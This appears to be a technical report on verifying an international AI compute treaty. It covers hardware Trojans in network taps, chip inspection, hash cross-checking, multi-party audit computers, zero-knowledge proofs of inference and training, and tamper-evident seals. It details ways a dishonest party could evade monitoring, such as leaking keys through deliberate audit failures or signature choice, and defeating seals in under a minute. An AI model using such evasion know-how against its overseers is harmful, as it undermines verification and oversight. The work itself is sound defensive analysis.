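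Researchers have used the published design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors to show how an attacker could sabotage it. The generator combines two 128-bit registers of random data. An attacker could hold constant all of one register and all but 32 bits of the other, leaving only 32 random bits behind each output. The numbers would still pass NIST's standard tests of randomness, and the chip would pass its own self-test. But a key made from them would have only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in 72 minutes. If a verifier's tap used such a generator to create its signing key, the prover could find the key and forge hashes.

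In a second example, Becker and colleagues changed only the power consumption of two small circuits in an encryption chip. The chip still computed correctly, but anyone who measured its power use and knew what to look for could recover the secret key. A prover would be well placed to measure the tap's power use because it supplies the tap's electricity.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that such changes can be seen with an electron beam. Becker and colleagues had thought a year earlier that they would be extremely difficult to see, and Cankaya is too pessimistic in still describing them as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Sugawara's team polished a chip down to the layer where the wires meet the silicon and scanned it with the beam, which knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged.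 Where the dopants let current flow in from a large area of silicon, new electrons quickly replace the lost ones, and the spot looks brighter. All four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon showed up as different shades.

Their test chip, made with an old 180-nanometre process, hid its function by the same trick but was not itself a Trojan. Telling all four combinations apart took four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images would cover a small encryption circuit at the lower magnification, so it might need over 1,200 at the higher one. Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging an entire modern chip this way to be costly and difficult.

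### Finding 37 changes out of 40

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), the best public test of ordinary inspection, compared four real chips with their design files. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team altered the files instead, making each chip appear to have four added cells and six replaced ones. Cells are the standard building blocks that carry out logic operations. A second team ground away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

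| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Puschner saw cause for "cautious optimism".

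These chips were small, though, and the examined area of the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre. At the same rate, examining a chip of 100 square millimetres with one microscope would take about five months and produce some 37,000 false alarms for people to check. Better microscopes, clean rooms and software would reduce both the time and the number of false alarms.

In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with improved software, which compares the positions of tiny vertical connections in each cell, and found every planted change. But they also compared all pairs of cells with the same width and different functions, and found five pairs at 28 nanometres that looked identical. In most of the closest pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. The researchers then prepared the layout of a small processor in which swapping just two cells for similar-looking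 ones would make it treat all software as fully privileged. They did not manufacture it, but their images of the individual cells suggest that the usual inspection would miss the change.

A verifier that designs its own tap can largely avoid this problem by not using cells that have a lookalike, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the loss of speed and the added area to be minimal. But they assume that the attacker only swaps cells, and they think no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything. Inspection could still deter a foundry that fears exposure, particularly with the older processes, where inspection found every change.

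### Thirty years of warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers faced this problem long before AI. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurement would reveal how the warhead works. They therefore need an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and releases only a simple result. Brookhaven National Laboratory developed one called CIVET, which measured gamma rays in fine detail. Sandia National Laboratories developed another, TRIS, which compared a coarser measurement with a stored template from a reference warhead.

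Engineers could build such devices, but they could not convince both the host and the inspectors to trust them. The host feared the electronics might leak secrets, and the inspectors feared a hidden switch that would make a fake warhead pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system.

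Their own prototype uses a 6502, a processor from the 1970s with only about 4,200 transistors. Its features are 8 micrometres wide, nearly 300 times the size of those on Puschner's smallest chip, which makes them far easier to inspect. Its designers also could not have foreseen this use and prepared a backdoor for it.

A 6502 is much too slow for a network tap. It runs at roughly a million cycles a second, while a full 100-gigabit fibre carries 12.5 billion bytes a second. Even if each processor could handle a byte per cycle, one fibre would need 12,500 of them. The argument for trusting a chip because of its age is easier to apply to faster chips. A verifier could buy chips made before anyone proposed a treaty, which would rule out a Trojan aimed at treaty taps but not a general-purpose backdoor.

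*Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a method by Kemp and colleagues that protects the secret measurement with a physical hash and uses no electronics or software. Glass splitters also work without electronics, but splitting light is far simpler than hashing network traffic, and nobody has proposed a glass tap.

A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, and microscopes destroy the chip they examine, so inspectors cannot use them on chips that will go into service. Showing that a chip matches its design proves little if the design is flawed. Inspectors can also search only for tricks they know about, and a state may know others.

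### Making a Trojan hard to aim

A verifier cannot prove that its chips contain no Trojans, so it has to make a successful Trojan unlikely. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys countermeasures and concludes that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining several layers of protection and giving the strongest protection to the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Monitoring chips would belong in that group, and there would be few enough of them to justify expensive precautions.

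FPGAs make it harder to target a Trojan because the buyer configures the circuit after delivery. The foundry doesn't know which part of the chip will compute hashes, and the buyer can arrange the circuit differently on each device. But some parts of an FPGA are fixed, including those that load the configuration, and a Trojan there could alter any circuit. An FPGA also conflicts with the goal of minimal logic because, even if the tap's circuit is small, it runs on a chip with billions of transistors. A custom chip could be much simpler and use an older process that is easier to inspect, but its foundry would know what the chip was for.

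Neither choice covers the transceivers that turn light into bits. Cankaya points out that these contain their own sophisticated signal processors, and that securing their supply chain well enough to satisfy even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. A corrupted transceiver could give an uncompromised FPGA the wrong data to hash.

Testing randomly selected chips can catch a foundry that alters only some of them, but a small sample may miss every altered chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes how a foundry might use a separate mask for a few bank-card chips in a batch of 100 or more, so that destroying a handful for inspection would not show that the rest were safe. If ten chips out of 100 contain a Trojan, a laboratory that destroys five at random has a 58% chance of missing all ten.

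A tap maker could afford to destroy far more of its chips. Suppose the verifier buys 200 FPGAs, sends 50 chosen at random to a laboratory for destructive inspection, installs 50 and keeps 100 as spares. If the foundry altered ten of the 200, the laboratory has a 95% chance of destroying at least one of them. If the foundry altered only one, that chip is as likely to end up in the laboratory as in a working tap, and the foundry cannot choose which link the chip would monitor. If it altered all 200, it would be exposed as soon as the laboratory recognised the Trojan in any of them. These odds are useful only if the laboratory can recognise Trojans, and they don't apply to a flaw in the design, which every chip would share.

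Buying extra chips would add little to the cost of a data centre. Cankaya's estimate for tapping the edge of a site with 200,000 accelerators includes 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each. Buying four for every one installed would raise that bill from $750,000 to $3 million, or about 0.03% of the price of a $9.3 billion data centre. The laboratory work would cost more and may be the limiting factor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues whose top level includes destructive testing of hardware samples. They considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

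The prover would also have to accept the selection as random and the laboratory's findings as honest. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, suggests registering every chip publicly and then shuffling the batch using a public source of random numbers. The organisers could alter some chips, commit in advance to which ones they are, secretly add them to the batch, and see how many the laboratory finds. The share it finds would provide the detection rate assumed in the calculation above. The notes leave open how a half-destroyed chip could still prove its identity, which matters if one side accuses the other of faking the evidence.

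A verifier can also buy from several suppliers. Cankaya would ideally build each tap from separate, very simple devices with different supply chains and compare the hashes the devices produce. If an attacker had a 10% chance of corrupting each of three suppliers, it would have only a 0.1% chance of corrupting all three, and the three Trojans would also have to produce the same false hash. But the 0.1% figure holds only if the suppliers are independent, and three brands of FPGA may well come from the same foundry, which for the most advanced chips would usually be TSMC.

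Finally, inspectors could watch the chips being made. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, employee interviews and permanent monitoring at chip plants, which they think states could introduce in under a year. Their proposal is meant for accelerators, but the same inspectors could follow a batch of monitoring chips through production.

### The case for a chip both sides trust

All these remedies help one side trust its own device. A chip that both sides trusted would simplify the system, because it could check compliance itself and report the result. It could also sit closer to the computation than a network tap.

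Petrie and Aarne propose such a chip as part of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. Their guarantee processor, attached to each accelerator inside a protective enclosure, would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules. The design would be open source so outsiders could look for backdoors and deliberate flaws. Changing the rules would require approval from enough of the stakeholders named in advance. Unlike a tap, the processor could also block forbidden work before it runs. In its strongest form, it would control the data going in and out of the accelerator, so nobody would need to trust the accelerator's electronics.

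An open design does not prove that the foundry followed it, so FlexHEG has the same problem as a tap, but on a much larger scale. A site with 200,000 accelerators might need 200,000 guarantee processors instead of a few hundred monitoring chips. Building the processor into the accelerator would at least prevent anyone from diverting accelerators before the processor was added. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that such accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, this would happen in 2030 at the earliest, well after Petrie and Aarne's target of 2027. Adding the processor to existing accelerators, for example by replacing the network card, would be faster but would need extra protection along the supply chain.

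Chips with trusted execution environments are already available. When a machine with such a chip starts up, the chip can sign a statement of which software is running, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A remote user who trusts the manufacturer can then trust the statement. But one company may fill most of the roles in this chain. Intel, for example, designs the chips, makes them and runs the service that certifies them, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that current versions depend on an honest manufacturer and do not protect against physical attacks. In 2025, several research teams confirmed the lack of physical protection by extracting secrets from Intel and AMD environments with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory.

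These assumptions suit a company that rents computers from a cloud provider and trusts Intel, but not a treaty under which the prover has the machine in its own building and the manufacturer may answer to the verifier's government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but it had no generally accepted way to prove this. The Chinese and American governments would each have the same suspicion of a guarantee processor from a supplier in the other country.

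Cankaya recommends that researchers give mutually trusted processors very low priority. In his design, each side relies on its own chips and cross-checks the other's outputs. Two correctly working chips always produce the same hash from the same bytes, so the prover can check every bit that a tap sends without knowing what is inside the tap. The builders of information barriers failed at a much harder task, because radiation measurements are noisy and even two correctly working detectors give slightly different readings.

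Cankaya's argument seems the stronger one for a treaty that states might want within a few years, given how little three decades of warhead research achieved with far simpler devices. It could weaken later if frontier training comes to fit inside a single rack, as Cankaya expects, because taps on the outside links would then reveal less about the training and a processor beside each accelerator would become more valuable.

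His approach also assumes that each verifier can make chips at home. Even the United States has a limited choice of suppliers. By early 2024 its defence programme for trusted chips had accredited 82, of which 16 offered foundry services, according to CSIS's *Trusted Chips*. Most countries have no suitable foundry and would have to rely on an ally's chips or on someone else's inspection of them. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third-party authorities to verify chip production, along with ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. Such an authority might satisfy a small state wanting to take part in inspections, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept its word about a chip made by the other.

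## How each side checks the other's devices

Because neither side can prove that the other's chips are uncompromised, in the 2026 designs each side receives a copy of whatever the other's device sends and recomputes it on its own hardware. If the two match, the content cannot carry a secret, so Cankaya concludes that no digital device needs the trust of both sides.

This approach works only if a message has a single correct value that both sides can compute. A hash always has one. The result of a replay has one if the replay matches the original to the last bit. A judgement about what someone used a model for has one only if both sides run exactly the same program. The approach is therefore more reliable at the tap than in the auditing environment.

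### The parts both sides must trust

Both sides still have to rely on the parts that control which data reaches each device. Cankaya names three: splitters that copy light, data diodes that let it pass in only one direction, and enclosures that stop signals from bypassing the splitters and diodes.

Manufacturers make the simplest kind of splitter by fusing the glass cores of two fibres so that light crosses from one to the other. The part contains no electronics, so inspectors only have to confirm with a microscope that nobody has added any. If that requires taking splitters apart, Cankaya wants staff to be able to swap them during operation, so that inspectors can send any of them to a laboratory at any time.

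A data diode can be an optical isolator, which blocks light travelling backwards. But an isolator works only for certain wavelengths, and an ordinary transceiver can both send and receive. Cankaya therefore also wants the sending end to have a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end to have no laser. Splitters on both sides of the isolator let the prover watch for light going the wrong way, which would be a sign of tampering.

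The splitters need isolators too, because a fused splitter works in reverse and someone could send light into an output and back towards the source. Cankaya and colleagues combine a splitter with an isolator so that the prover can watch the verifier's link without interfering with it.

Enclosures are the least developed of the three. Standards exist for secure rooms, but it is much less clear how to seal an existing data centre cheaply enough to do it everywhere.

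### How a hash leaves the building

The verifier owns the tap, which sits in the prover's building and handles readable traffic. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each of the tap's hashes goes through four steps.

| Step | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| The verifier's tap sends the hash down a dedicated fibre | The prover inventing its own record of the traffic |
| A splitter copies the hash to the prover, who recomputes it from stored traffic | The tap sending stolen data in place of a hash |
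| The prover's relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends the hash on a schedule | The tap hiding data in the timing, wavelength or polarisation of its light |
| A second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original | The relay changing or dropping hashes |

The prover has to recompute every hash because encrypted data looks as random as a hash. If the tap replaced one 256-bit hash with 256 bits of an encrypted secret, nobody could tell by looking.

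The relay could hold each hash until the prover had checked its copy and the result matched. If the relay forwarded each hash at once, the prover would discover a theft only after the secret had leaked. A delay of a second or so would do little harm because auditors may not need the hash for months, but the arrival times that both sides record would become slightly less precise.

Signatures complicate this check. The tap signs its hashes so that the verifier can detect forgeries, but the prover cannot recompute the signatures without the signing key. Many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message, so a dishonest tap could hide data in its choice among them. At a site that sends 200 million packets a second, hashed in groups of 100, the tap would sign two million hashes a second. If it hid one bit in each signature, it could leak a one-terabyte model in about 46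 days. Schemes such as BLS, which allow only one valid signature per message, would prevent this.

If the relay altered a hash, the verifier would eventually notice the invalid signature at home. The second splitter adds a check on site, which shows that the fault lies in the relay and not on the long link abroad. But the device that finds the mismatch needs another way to report it, because the relay controls its normal outgoing connection.

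### An audit by three computers

For the auditing environment, Cankaya wants at least three computers inside the prover's data centre: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different hardware, software and supply chains. An audit would go as follows:

1. The verifier sends a list of hashes through a data diode, and splitters deliver it to all three computers.
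2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest and the details needed for a replay. Splitters copy these to all three as well.
3. Each computer checks, replays and screens the records independently.
4. The computers compare results, and nothing leaves unless all of them agree.
5. The verdict leaves through a relay with splitters, just as a hash does, and both parties receive it.

The one-way entry matters because these computers handle model weights and customers' data. If the link that brings in challenges could also carry light outwards, data could leave through it without going through the comparison.

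Giving the computers copies of the same inputs prevents either side from sending one computer secret instructions or different evidence. A splitter guarantees that the computers receive the same light, but they might still read different bits from it. For example, a prover could send a pulse so weak that one receiver reads a 1 and another a 0. Checking the traffic against the recorded hashes would reveal the error, but the manifest and replay details would need their own checksums.

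When the computers compare their results, each side gets most of its protection from its own machine. If the verifier's computer tries to send out part of a model, its result won't match the one from the prover's computer, and the message stays inside. But if the prover has hacked the verifier's computer so that it approves a forbidden computation, the prover's computer will approve it too, and only the third party's machine can block it. A verifier worried about this could install two computers of its own, with different designs.

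The verdict contains as little information as possible. If the audit finds no problem, the verdict can consist of the challenged hashes, which the verifier already has. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Cankaya also describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most two bits.

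Even short answers can reveal secrets if the verifier chooses the questions. A screening program could check whether a model has more than 100 layers, and all three computers would give the same correct answer. Comparing outputs shows that the computers ran the program faithfully, but somebody still has to judge whether the program is acceptable. Cankaya suggests that a simple device could check that both sides had signed a program before the computers ran it. The prover could then veto new screening software, including software that could detect its cheating.

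### Leaking secrets by failing

Cankaya, citing work by Yen and Joye, counts one leaked bit for each deliberate failure of the verifier's computer. That estimate is too low if there are many audits in which the computer could fail. Suppose auditors make 3,000 checks a day and the agreement tolerates one fault a day. The computer could be programmed to fail any one check or none, so each day it could send one of 3,001 possible messages, which carries about 11.6 bits. At that rate it could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in just over three weeks without exceeding the fault limit.

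The parties could combine a day's checks into a single verdict, which would reduce the leak to about one bit a day. But if the verdict was a fail, the verifier would not know which record to investigate.

They also cannot set the allowance at zero, because honest machines sometimes fail. If each of three computers made an error in one check in 10,000, about one check a day would end without agreement. Letting two computers outvote the third would keep the audits running, but then the verifier's machine and the third party's could together release the prover's secrets. The prover would therefore probably insist on unanimity, which would let any side halt an audit. Repeating a failed check would resolve most accidental errors, but each repeat would give a dishonest machine another chance to signal.

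### Using a fast computer without trusting it

Replaying a large model takes powerful accelerators, whose chips and software are too complex for even one side to verify fully. Cankaya therefore splits each party's computer into a small trusted device, the instructor, which checks hashes and compares results, and a fast untrusted machine, the executor, which does the heavy computation.

Suppose the prover claims that an approved model wrote a reply, and offers as evidence a tensor recorded near the end of the computation. The instructor gives the executor the model and the tokens, but withholds the recorded tensor. The executor runs the model and returns the tensor it gets, and the instructor compares the two. The instructor withholds the recorded tensor because a Trojan that the prover had planted in the executor could simply return a copy of it. Without a copy, the Trojan has to do the computation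 to get a plausible answer, and if the record is false, the correct result won't match it.

The withheld answer must be hard to guess. A corrupted executor would guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, but it has practically no chance of guessing a tensor with thousands of entries. Withholding the model's reply is often impractical, because the fastest way to check a reply is to feed it back into the model.

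The method could still fail if the prover hid the expected answer in the inputs. Prompts can contain any text, so the prover could write a coded copy of the tensor, or instructions for producing it, into a prompt that a Trojan would recognise. The instructor could make this harder by giving the same job to executors from different makers and by mixing in jobs with known answers.

If this arrangement works, the verifier could use the same type of accelerator as the prover, even if it suspects the manufacturer. Using the same type makes an exact replay much easier. The verifier would need to build only the instructor at home, although Cankaya thinks this might require a custom FPGA design.

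### What earlier systems achieved

Cankaya points to several projects that used parts of this approach:

- N-Variant Systems runs differently built versions of one program on the same input and withholds the output until they agree. An attacker needs a single input that defeats every version.
- SAFER PATH uses a small trusted device to spread a program over many commercial processors that might contain Trojans. Its designers wanted the processors to be physically different, but their prototype had 30 identical cores on one FPGA.
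- TrustGuard puts a small device called a sentry between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic, checks the integrity of its memory and holds back any output until the checks pass.

TrustGuard comes closest to what an instructor would have to do. Its developers validated the design in simulation and built an FPGA prototype of the sentry with only 3,543 lines of hardware code. The sentry is small because the untrusted processor still does the complicated work of scheduling instructions and managing memory. Cankaya considers a device of this size simple enough to verify mathematically.

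These results support the individual ideas better than the whole system. TrustGuard assumes one sentry that everybody trusts, which rival states lack. SAFER PATH showed that a small device can coordinate many processors, but its cores were identical, so it does not show whether different cores would resist the same attack. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long used redundant computers that compare results, but mainly to catch accidental faults. Nobody has tested the whole system against attacks by states.

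### Shared flaws, power and installation

Comparison protects the verifier only if the prover cannot corrupt both the verifier's computer and the third party's. If the prover has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each, and the flaws are independent, it has a 1% chance of finding both. But if there is also a 5% chance that both machines contain the same flaw, perhaps in a common software library, the total rises to about 6%. Most of the risk then comes from the shared flaw, and adding a fourth computer with the same library would barely help.

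Real independence would be hard to achieve because all the computers have to follow the same replay instructions and produce identical results, including the same rounding errors. This encourages engineers to reuse code. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that got bit-identical results from language models on several types of Nvidia accelerator by fixing the order of operations and using 32-bit arithmetic. This is encouraging, but all the chips came from one manufacturer.

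The prover also supplies the data that these computers read, so it could hide an attack in a record. Hash commitments make this harder for the traffic itself, because the prover has to write the attack months before the audit, without knowing what software the auditors will use. The manifest and replay details could still carry an attack written on the day of the audit, unless the prover has to commit to them in advance too.

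Cankaya leaves open how to supply power to the taps and the auditing environment. The prover could briefly lower the voltage to make a chip miscalculate. The verifier's machine could vary its power use to signal secrets to someone monitoring the supply from outside. Batteries and filters beside each machine would reduce both risks, but the parties would have to inspect them too.

He also leaves secure installation unresolved, and small mistakes could defeat the scheme. If an installer connected the second splitter before the relay instead of after it, the verifier would compare the tap's hash with a copy of itself and miss any change. The parties could catch this error with a joint test in which the prover's relay alters a hash on purpose and the verifier's device has to detect it. They would need to repeat such tests after every repair.

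### Proofs instead of computers

Zero-knowledge proofs could make most of the auditing environment unnecessary. The prover would demonstrate that it had private data *w* for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is an agreed computation, x its public input and y its public output. In an audit, the private data would include the model's weights and the conversation, and the public data would include the tap's hashes. No machine belonging to the verifier would handle the prover's secrets.

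*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover rewrites the model as equations over whole numbers and commits to the weights and every intermediate value. Much of the model's computation consists of very long sums, and a protocol called sumcheck lets the prover show that a total is correct in a series of short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the prover answers with a simple polynomial, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false total has almost no chance of passing them all.

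Cankaya treats proofs as a fallback until they mature. He bases his cost estimates on zkLLM, a 2024 system, but later systems are much faster.

| System | What it proved | Time or speed on one accelerator | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds (A100) | Yes |
| *Sable* | A pass over 16,384 tokens, 32 billion parameters | 398 seconds (RTX PRO 6000) | No |
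| FlashProve | Windows of 1,024 tokens, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 111 tokens a second (H100) | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds (A100) | Yes |

FlashProve comes from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that its overhead is 70 to 95 times. *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves.

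Random sampling makes that affordable. At the speed in the table, one H100 running FlashProve could prove about 9,400 windows a day, while zkLLM would need almost 90 accelerators to match it. *Sable* puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 3,000 such checks would cost about $190. Proofs for frontier models would cost more, but price is no longer the main objection to proving inference.

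By default, FlashProve checks only one token per window, and it doesn't check whether the prover sampled tokens with the right random numbers. Sable checks every generated token and the sampling, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. After about 20,000 proofs, a verifier could reconstruct a secret model. At 3,000 checks a day, that would take about a week.

### Matching the proof to the model in use

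FlashProve and *Sable* both prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while data centres normally run models with rounded decimals. In tests where each model picked its most likely next token, FlashProve's version chose a different token from the ordinary model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text, and *Sable*'s did so at 13.7%. An honest reply of a few hundred tokens would almost certainly contain a mismatch, so the proof would not match the traffic that the tap had hashed.

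The prover could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its users. The loss of quality may be acceptable, because *Sable*'s whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But a treaty would then dictate how companies run their models.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) removes the need for a substitute model. The system proves replies from ordinary AI services without changing how they run, by checking each operation against rules for permissible rounding. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. It checks an 8-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. For a treaty, the next step is to measure how much freedom the rounding rules leave, because a prover could use that freedom to hide messages in its replies.

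A proof also has to refer to the traffic that crossed the fibre. The prover can include the tap's hash in the computation and prove that the conversation produces it. *Sable* contains a circuit for BLAKE3 hashes that takes 2.8 microseconds for each 64-byte block. If the taps used BLAKE3, a group of 100 packets of 200 bytes each would add only about a millisecond to that part of the proof.

Proofs would shift much of the trust to software. An error in the proof system could let the prover prove something false, and running the same checker on another machine would not reveal the error. FlashProve's protocol has been verified with the proof checker Lean, but the programs that carry it out have only been tested. Each side could write its own checker and compare the results, as it would with hashes. Most proof systems also reveal a model's architecture, such as the number of layers, though they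 hide its weights.

### Training is harder to prove

Proving training takes far more computation than proving inference. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves, according to Xia and colleagues, and fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model. Baker and colleagues had estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times for proving training.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only randomly chosen parts of a training run. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure beforehand, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. When an auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it and proves that samples of the calculation are consistent with those hashes.

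The design would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, and a working prototype would take an estimated 36 months or so. Most of the added cost comes from making the computation repeatable, which would add an estimated 1.6–8.2%, based on a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The cost estimate excludes generating the proofs, and the design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which are both important in frontier models.

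Even this scheme needs network taps, because a developer that produced all the hashes itself could fabricate a consistent record of a training run while its accelerators did something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have auditors install taps between the machines and require the proofs to match the observed traffic. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the verifier's computers in the auditing environment, but the verifier would still have to protect its own devices in the prover's building.

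## Tamper resistance and the guarded perimeter

Comparing outputs protects both sides only while the verifier's devices remain as it installed them. A prover could open a tap, copy its signing key and sign hashes of traffic that never existed. It could also send data around the tap. The verifier therefore has to protect its devices and close off the space around the accelerators.

### What a tap, a warden and a cable each need

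Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) distinguish several kinds of protection in *Anti-Tamper Radio*. A tamper-evident device shows an inspector afterwards that someone has interfered with it, for example through a coating that deforms permanently. A tamper-resistant device, such as a safe, makes interference slow and expensive. A tamper-responsive device has sensors that detect an attack as it happens and trigger a reaction, usually the erasure of secret keys.

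The monitoring equipment needs different mixtures of these.

| Device | What an attacker would want | Protection it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | The signing key, to forge hashes | A response that erases the key, a case strong enough to give the response time, and visible evidence |
| Warden | Unused random numbers, or a changed circuit that stops cleaning the traffic | A response that erases the numbers, and evidence of any change |
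| Cable | A path around the tap | Evidence only, because a cable holds no secrets to erase |

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, because a state that wants to avoid detection will avoid leaving marks. But for a tap, evidence alone could come too late. If the prover stole the key the day after an inspection, it could forge hashes until the next one, and by then a forbidden training run might be over.

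### Seals that took 43 seconds to defeat

Seals are the oldest kind of tamper evidence. Johnston (2006) explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a lock delays an intruder and an alarm summons help, while a seal only records that someone got in. A seal should break easily and be hard to repair. Simple seals are metal straps with serial numbers. Some electronic seals send pulses of light around a loop of fibre and register when the pulses stop arriving. These would suit a cable or a cabinet door.

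Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tried to defeat seals, meaning to open and reclose them without an inspector noticing. In an early study, Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported defeating all 94 seals they examined. By 2006 the team had studied 244 in detail and defeated every one, including seals used in nuclear applications. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, give the results for one practised person working alone with simple tools:

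- The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds.
- Devising the attack took 2.3 hours on average, with a median of 12 minutes, though becoming proficient often took much longer.
- Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack.

At the average speed, someone could defeat the seals on 50 taps in about 70 minutes. A seal is therefore of little use to a treaty unless cameras or guards watch it without even a one-minute gap. Needing practice would hardly delay a state, which could train its staff on copies of the seals.

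The team found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60% of its attacks and more difficult ones to another 27%. Most of the simple ones changed how people installed and inspected the seals. Inspectors would need training and examples of tampered seals, because expertise alone may not help. At a conference on seals, Johnston asked 72 specialists in tamper detection to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had opened. They did no better than guessing, even though they knew that some of the packages had been opened. Packaging is, however, easier to defeat than a good seal.

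Johnston continued this kind of work at Argonne National Laboratory. The laboratory's *Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team* (2012) lists him as the contact for a team that specialised in seals, nuclear safeguards and intrusion detection.

An ordinary seal must preserve the evidence of a break-in until somebody looks, and the intruder can remove that evidence first. Johnston and colleagues instead use what they call anti-evidence, which is information that the seal stores while the container is closed and erases when someone opens it. Their Time Trap, a prototype with $8 of parts, sits inside a container and calculates a new two-letter code every minute from a secret key. When light enters the container, the device erases the key within microseconds and freezes the time and code on its display. An inspector who opens an untouched container sees the current time and the matching code. After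 a break-in, the display shows the time of the break-in, and an intruder who wants to fake a later time has only a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the matching code.

A tap that erases its signing key works on the same principle, with a much longer key. It has the same drawback, because it has to treat a failing battery as an attack.

### Random marks and keys in the wall

An inspector can also check whether a device is the original by looking for a pattern that nobody could reproduce. With some fibre-optic seals, the inspector photographs the end of a bundle of fibres at installation and again later, and the pictures differ if someone has cut or replaced the bundle. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey by Cankaya, suggests casting electronics in clear resin mixed with reflective particles and recording where the particles lie. This would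 reveal whether someone had later opened or swapped the device, but not whether someone had altered it before pouring the resin.

Marks only help when someone inspects them, whereas a conductive mesh works continuously. The manufacturer wraps the electronics in a mesh of fine wires, and a sensor measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through it changes the reading, and the device erases its keys. Hardware security modules, the specialised computers that banks and cloud companies use to guard keys, have relied on such meshes for decades.

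A US standard, FIPS 140, rates these modules from level 1 to level 4. From level 3 upwards, a module has to detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on the market, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model had been broken. This record is hard to interpret because manufacturers keep their defences secret and a state that could defeat one would be unlikely to announce it. Meshes also make repairs difficult, since nobody can open one and reseal it.

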